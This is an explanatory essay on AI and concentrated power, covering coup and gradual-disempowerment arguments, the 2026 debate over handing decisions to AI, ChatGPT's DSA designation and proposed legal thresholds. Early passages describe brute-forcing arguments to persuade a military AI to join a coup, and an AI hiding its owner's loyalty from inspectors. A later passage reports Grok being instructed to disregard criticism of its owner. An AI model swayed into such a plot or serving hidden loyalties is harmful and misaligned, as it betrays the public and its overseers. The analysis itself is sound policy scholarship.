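When people share a judgment, a large staff is a weaker safeguard than it would be if each person decided independently, and a ruler gains less by cutting it. But the overall figures don't show that a large staff still helps most against the worst orders. When an order looks plainly criminal, at least one of 1,000 people is practically certain to refuse, while there is a 39 percent chance that none of ten will. The real figures are unknown, and a ruler who kept only ten people would presumably choose the most loyal.

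A government's entire AI workforce could consist of copies of one model. If that model refuses an order, all the copies may refuse, which would be a stronger check on the government than any human staff. But if it complies, none of the copies will object. Its response would depend largely on how the developer had trained it, which is why some researchers want to train AI to follow the law.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader with enough computing power could also search for arguments that convince a military AI to join a coup. If each new argument had an independent 1 percent chance of working, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The same arithmetic protects the public when a plot needs all of 1,000 people to agree. In practice, the attempts on an AI would not be independent, and a well-built system would report them. But a general who asked 1,000 officers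 to join a plot would probably be arrested well before hearing from all of them.

### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could also lose their influence without anyone seizing power, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. The idea is that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if everyone keeps their legal rights. These changes could reinforce one another, because those who grow rich from AI can buy political influence and use it to protect their wealth.

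Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people work more productively and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Davidson and colleagues compare this with the "resource curse", in which governments that get most of their revenue from oil or minerals often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens.

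Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote the report on coups, does not expect Americans to lose the right to vote. In an interview with Qureshi, she imagined a future where elections continue but parties choose candidates with the help of AI that favors the big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the most generous benefits. They grow richer and are fairly content, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

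A coup involves an illegal act and someone to blame, so courts and loyal soldiers have something to oppose. Gradual disempowerment may involve neither. A tax office that automates its call center breaks no law, and the public may like the shorter waiting times. But each step removes people who could have refused an unlawful order, which would make a later coup easier.

Retired people are some evidence against this argument. Most of them no longer work, yet governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care, largely because they vote. Citizens without jobs could have the same power as long as elections decide who governs.

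*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption. If AI caused mass unemployment or political turmoil, the investment that funds it might disappear. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not prove that people have lost control permanently, because they may still be able to replace the system or change the rules. Anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why those options would disappear.

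### What officials do besides obey

The sceptics' main objection is that officials do much more than carry out orders. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on work by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who regard AI as a "social technology" like markets and bureaucracies. All three organize large numbers of people by simplifying information about them. Prices, census categories and language models' summaries all leave out most of the facts.

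According to the essay, people who expect AI to replace officials misunderstand what officials do. The Work Projects Administration, which created jobs during the Great Depression, had to both stimulate the economy and give the unemployed immediate help. These aims often conflicted, and no formula could determine how much of one was worth giving up for the other. Officials at every level make such choices and adjust their plans to one another's. They also notice when a case doesn't fit the rules. Statistical models do best with common cases and can assign high confidence to wrong answers about rare ones.

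When autocrats punish dissent, people hide it, so the government's AI has little useful data for predicting who will rebel. Subordinates also lie to their superiors. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials manipulated the figures. If the leaders relied on AI reports instead, officials would try to manipulate the documents the AI reads. The essay tentatively predicts that a bureaucracy using AI will be harder to control than critics fear or enthusiasts hope.

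These are good reasons to doubt that AI could soon run a ministry well, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could help someone seize or keep power, because a ruler may be satisfied with a badly run ministry. The essay cites Maoist China, where inflated harvest figures led the government to take too much grain. More than 30 million people starved, but the Communist Party stayed in power. Sending out ten thousand eviction notices also takes much less judgment than running a jobs program.

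However, uncertainty about how AI would behave in rare cases may deter plotters. Coups are very unusual, and an army would probably not train its robots for one. The plotters could not be sure what the robots would do, just as they cannot be sure about human soldiers. Hadshar adds that they might fear the AI would turn on them.

### Slow adoption, electricity and rivals

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread over decades because organizations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. Government offices have old computer systems, strict procurement rules and unions, so they may change more slowly than most organizations. If so, courts and legislatures would have time to respond.

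A leader may fire officials before AI can replace them, though. The Knight essay describes a conversation shortly after Trump's election in 2024 with someone close to DOGE, the cost-cutting project led by Elon Musk. Asked whether firing many experts would harm national security, this person said it would not matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and make most of their jobs unnecessary. A government that fires its experts for this reason loses people who could refuse an order, whether or not AI can replace them. If AI can't yet do their work, the government also loses much of its ability to get things done, which limits what its leader can do even with fewer people to refuse.

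An AI workforce also needs chips and electricity. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. A million would be too few to replace a large country's government and army, while ten billion is more than the world's population.

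Rulers would therefore depend on the people who run data centers and power stations and on the companies that make chips. These people could also refuse, and cutting power to one building might stop more work than a strike by a whole department. But a data center employs far fewer people than an army, so a ruler would have fewer people to win over or guard. A foreign chipmaker can refuse to sell new chips but cannot easily disable those it has already delivered.

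Other powerful people and institutions may be the best protection. Almost everyone would lose if a handful of people took control, including most people who are powerful today. Hadshar counts this as one of the main reasons for optimism. Judges, rival companies and other countries can resist, and AI might help large numbers of ordinary people organize. In 2026 a federal judge ruled against the government's retaliation against Anthropic, but the Pentagon continued to treat the company as a risk.

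Rivals can resist only if they notice what is happening in time, and secrecy or very fast progress could prevent that. Rivals may also make a seizure of power more likely, because if each side believes the other is about to seize power, it may try to act first. Closer government supervision could stop an AI company from staging a coup, but it could also make it easier for officials to stage one.

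### Which steps have evidence

The evidence that AI can do office work is strongest in programming. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude already wrote more than 90 percent of the company's codebase in September. People still controlled important steps, and Demirer and colleagues found that software releases rose much less than coding did. Governments are also starting to use AI agents. The Knight essay reports that a senior Pentagon official wants employees to have agents check proposed actions against the national defense strategy.

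AI is much further behind at physical work, so replacing soldiers with machines is still a forecast. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But they say robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself.

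Some evidence shows that AI can serve its owner's personal interests. In 2025, for example, Grok was instructed to disregard certain criticism of Musk and Trump, though users soon found the instruction. Hiding an AI's loyalty to its owner from an army's inspectors would be far harder. There is no publicly known case of anyone doing this, or of a government using AI to carry out an order its own staff had refused.

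Davidson and colleagues said in 2025 that the risks they describe require AI far more capable than any that existed then. In December 2025 Hadshar told Qureshi that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved further. AI has improved a great deal since, but mostly at work done on computers. The argument for taking these forecasts seriously is that a government that has already replaced its soldiers would be very hard to stop.

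### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 25) that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They reason, much as advocates of self-driving cars do, that once AI is clearly better than people at preventing deaths, refusing to rely on it starts to look irrational or even wrong.

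Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." The same month, he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

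Executives at other companies had already criticized the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, told Axios that the view is very common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. In 2025, shortly before joining the Trump White House, Ball wrote that AI agents would let leaders command thousands or millions of workers in unison. He linked this to the theory that a president should have full control of the executive branch.

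Amodei responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He said he opposes having AI govern a society but often supports having it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

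*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control without building their products any differently. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei also had commercial reasons to respond, because Anthropic had gone public the week before and its shares fell below their initial price that day.

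The executives mostly disagreed about whether AI should make decisions. The danger that Davidson and colleagues describe comes from AI carrying out decisions, so it remains even if people make all of them. Automating eviction notices, for example, removes a clerk who might have refused to send one. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks does not address this danger, because sending an eviction notice is a task, like writing software. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare addresses it by keeping a person in a position to refuse an order to kill, but Amodei says democracies may one day need the weapons that his company now refuses to support.

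## ChatGPT under the EU's platform law

More than 180 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function in an average month. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). EU lawmakers wrote the DSA with social media, online shops and search engines in mind, and adopted it in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission had to fit a chatbot into one of the law's categories, and its choice affects how much of ChatGPT the law covers.

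### The 45 million threshold

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Under Article 33, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, the Commission must adjust this figure if the population changes by at least 5 percent. Companies count their own users and publish the result at least every six months. A service that passes 45 million faces the heavier duties only after the Commission designates it, and the company then has four months to comply.

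OpenAI counts only users of ChatGPT's search function, which it launched in October 2024. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Reporting period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
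| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million on October 22, 2025, and the designation came more than ten months later. In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, still hoped to finish by the end of March (Stieffatre, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*). In late April the Commission was still undecided (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The heavier duties begin in January 2027, more than 14 months after OpenAI first reported numbers above the threshold. Since those numbers were always well above it, the delay was probably due to questions about the law's definitions.

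### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the DSA's definition of a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". When ChatGPT searches the web, it sends queries to outside search providers and writes one answer from their results, often with links. Google's list of links and ChatGPT's paragraph both present search results.

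*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) finds further support in the EU's AI Act, a separate law on AI systems. According to the Act's preamble, one possible way to provide a search engine is through a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results into a single answer.

But ChatGPT can also answer without searching, using only what the model learned in training. The Commission therefore calls it a "hybrid service", one that responds to prompts in general and sometimes searches the web to do so. Lorente and Gardhouse would count these answers as search too, because they meet the same need for information. This argument is weaker, because it is hard to describe answering from training alone as a search of all websites.

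The legal scholar Tobias Mast considers the classification defensible, but points out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) that lawmakers designed the DSA for services that spread other people's content, while chatbots also produce their own. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, had doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the law's basic categories. Two days after the designation, the Commission had published only a brief explanation, not the decision itself, which made its reasoning hard to assess.

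The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform, like Facebook or X. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, explains that that label might have helped OpenAI. Platforms have limited liability for what their users post, and the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content. American courts face much the same problem with Section 230.

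One part of ChatGPT resembles a platform. Paying users can create "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and documents, and publish them for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that custom GPTs meet the DSA's definition of a platform, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they have enough users to pass the threshold.

### What OpenAI will have to do

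OpenAI must assess every year how ChatGPT's design and use could contribute to "systemic risks", and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include harm to minors, mental health, fundamental rights and elections, and the spread of illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Slaughter and May says OpenAI must also do an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. These extra assessments could be frequent, because AI companies change their products quickly.

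A risk assessment could show whether OpenAI tests for patterns like the one Timoneda found, in which its GPT-5.5 gave liberals and conservatives different answers about abortion. But OpenAI writes the assessment and chooses most of the tests. A company that slanted its chatbot on purpose would probably not list this as a risk.

The yearly independent audit is a partial check on that. Auditors can ask for internal records that outside researchers never see. If a company logs every edit to its system prompt, an auditor could find out who made and approved each edit, which the public never learned about Grok's prompt in May 2025. But OpenAI pays for the audit, and the auditor judges whether the company has complied with the DSA, not whether ChatGPT's answers are fair. A yearly audit is also slow compared with how briefly a problem can last. The code that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts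 in July 2025 was active for about 16 hours.

Researchers will be able to request data that OpenAI does not publish. They have had this right with other designated services since October 29, 2025, according to Datenschutz Hamburg's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Regulators vet the applicants, and the research must help explain systemic risks or test a company's measures against them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using this procedure to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. With similar data from OpenAI, researchers could find out which sources ChatGPT cites on election questions, and whether an update changed those sources.

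The DSA also gives unvetted researchers a right to publicly accessible data. This covers millions of posts on X but much less on ChatGPT, where most conversations are private. Even vetted researchers may get only totals or anonymized extracts, because people tell chatbots about their health and marriages, and OpenAI can invoke trade secrets. Totals would not show what ChatGPT told one voter over several months. The right to data also doesn't include a right to run experiments, so OpenAI could still refuse to let researchers test different system prompts on its users.

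The last major duty is to keep a public archive of advertisements. OpenAI had begun showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation. An archive lets anyone look up who paid for an ad and which groups of users it targeted. A journalist could use it to find out that a political party had aimed an ad at young voters. OpenAI says that ads are separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. The archive can't confirm this, because it contains the ads but not the conversations in which they appeared. For the same reason, it wouldn't show any slant in the answers that nobody had paid for.

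### Whether ordinary conversation is covered

All these duties will reveal less if they apply only when ChatGPT searches the web. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that it did so for 46 percent of prompts, so the duties would miss more than half of its use. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should cover ChatGPT's answer when a user asks who the candidates are, but it may not cover a conversation about which of them to vote for. Such a conversation is closer to the ones that changed people's preferences in experiments.

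The law requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and whether it covers ordinary chat may depend on that phrase. Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat could qualify as a related system. A good practical argument for including it is that ChatGPT can switch to search automatically. If the law covered only search, a single conversation could move in and out of its coverage without the user noticing, and OpenAI could reduce its obligations by making the model search less often.

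Vermeulen and Lemoine also mention a contrary precedent. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging. The comparison is imperfect, since Snapchat's users write their own messages, while OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's answers. But the Snapchat decision shows that the Commission can designate a popular app without covering all its uses.

A broad reading would also mean more work for OpenAI, which already has to assess risks under the AI Act. PYMNTS notes that the two laws' requirements don't match well. Mast hopes they can complement each other, with the AI Act covering the model and the DSA covering how people use the service built on it. If the Commission adopts the broad reading, OpenAI could ask the EU courts to reject it. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando have already challenged their own designations in those courts.

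### Enforcement so far

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. After a two-year investigation, it found that X's blue checkmarks deceived users, because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check. It also found that X had kept an inadequate advertising archive and obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last two breaches concern duties that OpenAI is about to take on.

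The fine was addressed to Elon Musk and xAI Holdings as well as X, and all three appealed in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. In July the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court over the fine. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, quote a Commission spokesman defending the EU's "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens.

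The Commission has since fined two shopping sites with Chinese owners, Temu in May 2026 (€200 million) and AliExpress in July (€550 million), mainly over illegal products. Both fines are larger than the earlier one, which weakens the American complaint that the EU singles out US companies. In *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, Hajdari puts total fines under the DSA at about €870 million, which is the sum of these three. None of the three punished a company for how its feed or chatbot influenced political opinions.

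An investigation of Grok is a closer test for OpenAI. Grok comes under the DSA without its own designation because it is built into X, which already has one. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could tell Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Vergnolle argues that the duty to assess risks should have helped prevent this, and doubts that the Commission can police more disputed harms if it fails here. A political slant would be one of these, because people disagree about what a neutral answer on immigration would be, while almost everyone agrees that such images are illegal.

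The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, but it works slowly. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) estimates that investigations usually take 18 to 24 months. If OpenAI broke the rules in January 2027 and the Commission opened a case at once, a decision would come between mid-2028 and early 2029. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model several times. *Searching for Answers* also warns that the Commission's decisions are open to American pressure, because it is a political body that handles trade disputes with Washington as well as DSA cases. The article suggests independent oversight as a remedy.

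### The Digital Markets Act

The designation may also make it more likely that another EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), will apply to ChatGPT. The DMA restricts "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses can hardly avoid using to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper's search engine is not allowed to rank the company's own products above those of its rivals. This rule would matter if people let ChatGPT choose where they shop or which news they read, and OpenAI began selling competing services.

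Generative AI is not on the DMA's list of regulated services, but search engines are. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think a gatekeeper designation is no longer far-fetched, although the test is harder to meet than the DSA's. As adopted in 2022, the DMA presumes a company is a gatekeeper only if, among other conditions, its service has had at least 45 million monthly EU users and 10,000 business users in each of the last three financial years. ChatGPT's search function passed 45 million only in 2025, so the presumption could not apply before 2028. The Commission can act sooner, but it must first investigate the market and show that OpenAI's position is strong and likely to last.

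The DMA could also help OpenAI. Google is already a gatekeeper and must share some of its search data with competing search engines. If ChatGPT counts as a search engine for this purpose too, the data could make OpenAI less dependent on Google, which refused OpenAI's request for search results.

Both laws rely heavily on the number of users, which is a reasonable measure of influence over what the public reads but a much weaker measure of what a model can do for the people who have it. Anthropic reported well under 45 million EU users in the six months to October 2025. Yet its Claude models were the most persuasive in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and the Pentagon had used them on classified systems. A company with a few thousand business customers could have the strongest model in the world and stay far below the DSA's threshold, which is one reason other laws use revenue or computing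 power instead.

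## The case for new legal limits, and the objections

Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and the EU adopted the Digital Services Act 16 years later. The only major law Congress has passed against a social media platform, in 2024, dealt with TikTok's Chinese ownership. By then the large platforms had enormous audiences and established advertising businesses, and anyone who left lost their followers.

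Many people who want new limits on AI point to the delay in regulating social media. They argue that AI gives companies, employers and governments powers that existing law hardly checks, so legal duties should begin when a company or a model reaches a set level of power, before people come to depend on it. This argument assumes that social media is a good guide to AI, and that lawmakers can measure power well enough to write a threshold into law.

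### Lessons from social media

In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) describe four choices that they think Americans got wrong with social media. Courts and regulators have to decide which people are responsible when software does something that would be illegal for a person. Congress has to decide whether to protect personal data, which the EU did nearly a decade ago. States can tax AI companies and spend the money on schools or job training, much as Maryland taxes digital advertising. And users can choose public or nonprofit products, such as Switzerland's Apertus model, instead of products from the largest companies.

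*AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) focuses on outside scrutiny. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, when social media companies were starting to let researchers see internal data. No American law required the companies to do this, and they later restricted access. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ads. X ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a public monitoring tool, in 2024.

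Chatbot companies likewise run their own safety tests and decide what counts as harmful. Belli would prefer something like EU food law, which defines what "safe" means, holds producers responsible and has public authorities take samples. But safety is easier to define for food, because people agree that salmonella is harmful, while many voters would not want a government to define a fair answer about abortion.

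AI companies also start with less legal protection than social media platforms had. According to Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, legal experts largely agree that Section 230 will not shield language models as it shields platforms. Older law already covers some of what AI does. Sanders and Schneier note that Air Canada had to honor a promise made by its customer service chatbot, and that the Federal Election Commission treats a deepfake of an opponent like an actor hired to impersonate that opponent. The EU has already added new law, adopting its AI Act in 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared.

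Early laws can also fail. Europe's data protection law is much stronger than anything in the United States, yet Belli concedes that the business of tracking people to sell advertisements still thrives.

The argument from delay is more convincing for powers that at first harm nobody in particular. A family can sue over a chatbot that endangered a child, but nobody has a claim when an agency replaces its clerks with AI agents, so lawsuits are unlikely to slow that change.

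### Rival diagnoses

Some scholars think that regulators of social media acted on the wrong theory, so acting sooner would not have been enough. Arun, in *Restricting Platform Creep*, argues that the largest technology companies combine influence over communication, over institutions that produce knowledge, such as newspapers and universities, and over the laws that govern the companies. Antitrust law can weaken one company without changing the industry's practices, and rules for platforms can change those practices without reducing the industry's political influence. Arun therefore wants new regulators, stronger privacy law, and support for the press and universities. On this account, the number of users is a poor guide to which companies need regulating, because control of infrastructure doesn't depend on it.

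Monteiro's *Platform Federalism* (2026) focuses more on who decides. In a 2024 poll, 78 percent of Americans agreed that social media companies have too much power and influence in politics. Monteiro thinks both usual remedies fail. Laws that forbid platforms to discriminate by viewpoint, like Texas's, make moderation nearly impossible, while those that require risk reports and fair procedures, like the DSA, leave the company in charge.

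Monteiro would instead divide power on a platform as a federal constitution does. Communities of users would set most rules about content, ranking and site design, while the company would keep a short list of powers over the whole system. The two sides would decide who controls what through collective bargaining, and a company that refused to bargain could lose its legal immunity for users' posts.

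This could work on Reddit, which already consists of communities. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT, whose users mostly talk to it alone and have no common space to organize in. The threat of losing immunity is also weaker against an AI company, which may not have any.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) take a more radical view in *The Digital Gorilla*. They argue that lawmakers keep forcing AI into old categories such as product, platform or infrastructure, each of which captures only part of what it does. The Commission's decision to call ChatGPT a search engine is an example. The paper proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among the four. It argues that AI can exert power by making decisions about jobs, loans or public benefits with little human involvement. It does not claim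 that AI is conscious or should have rights.

The proposal's serious drawback is that it could distract attention from the people in control. Grok began talking about "white genocide" after someone edited its system prompt. Calling Grok an actor would not help anyone find out who made the edit, and xAI might even welcome the idea that its chatbot was partly responsible.

Abiri focuses on the rule-makers and asks what would make people accept their rules. Abiri argues that publicly recognized bodies should write the most important rules, companies should publish them with a record of every change, and people should be able to get an impartial review. A public record of changes would cost companies little, and it would have made the secret edits to Grok much harder to deny or hide.

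### Where duties begin

Most laws on frontier developers measure the computing power used to train a model in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights the model uses at a time by the number of text fragments in its training, then by six. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but below the 10²⁶ that defines a frontier model in California's SB 53.

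California imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

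| Rule | What it measures | What it triggers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Model tests, risk assessment, incident reports, security measures | How many copies run, and for whom |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, plus revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Companies that run a model somebody else trained |
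| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers' revenue, over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Strong developers that earn little |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the company is a large frontier developer | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Smaller developers, and whatever happens before the first audit |
| OpenAI leaders' proposal | Perplexity: how well a model predicts text | No progress past a limit until developers show adequate safeguards | Gains from later training |

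The DSA's threshold of 45 million users measures reach instead.

An advantage of basing a legal threshold on computing power is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, too little for California's law to apply. The European Commission can reduce this problem by changing its threshold or designating a model that falls below it.

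Belli mainly criticizes the AI Act and SB 53 for relying primarily on companies to assess themselves. Illinois's audits partly address this, but they don't start until 2028. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. A published framework can be anything from a real constraint to a marketing document, depending largely on how closely officials read it.

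### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's leaders want to measure how good a model is rather than how much computing power went into it. Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training.

If the model gave a 50 percent chance to the fragment that came next, its "loss" for that fragment is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. A higher chance gives a lower loss. The company averages the loss over a long test text. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to that average, so an average of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely fragments each time.

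OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems. This means the typical probability the models assigned to the right fragment of text rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

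Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

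Unlike computing power, perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers it a better guide for this reason, though perhaps still not the right one.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan expects companies facing a cap on pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which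 may be more dangerous.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Each company tests on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results. A company close to a limit could make its model look weaker by switching to code that is harder to predict.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap would still slow progress. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose about 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall. If that held under a cap, a year's progress would take nearly two years, with a range from about 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly to closed models. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

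### A million agents and forty customers

All these thresholds measure a model, its maker or its audience. Suppose a firm with 40 customers runs a million AI agents for itself, to trade shares, write software, study rivals and draft letters to officials. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as about 4 million full-time employees.

The DSA's rules for very large platforms start at 45 million users, so they don't apply to a firm with 40 customers. If the firm downloaded an open-weight model instead of training its own, it isn't a frontier developer under California law, whatever its revenue. A limit based on perplexity wouldn't help either, because running a million copies of a model doesn't change its perplexity.

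Now suppose the firm trained its own model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If it had $300 million in revenue, California would require it to report critical safety incidents but not to publish a framework. With $600 million, it would also have to publish a framework that covers the risks of using the model internally. But SB 53 addresses catastrophes, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks. Agents that lawfully outcompete other firms or flood officials with letters would not meet that definition.

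The EU AI Act might apply. Its preamble exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so a firm that never sold its model could dispute in court whether those duties apply.

A law could count the computing power that the firm uses to run its agents. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each fragment of text it writes. If each agent writes 50 fragments a second using 100 billion weights, a million agents perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²⁶ in a year. That is three times the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53, but the law counts only the computing used for training. Running this many agents takes a great many chips, which would be hard to hide from a regulator that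 inspected data centers or asked cloud companies for records.

Such a threshold would also apply to a hospital network that used as much computing power to read scans. Crossing it would give a regulator reason to ask questions, but it would be a poor basis for forbidding anything.

### Rules about use

Other proposals would regulate what AI may do, whoever runs it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break the law even when the person they work for orders it. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They would place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code, but language models can read laws as written.

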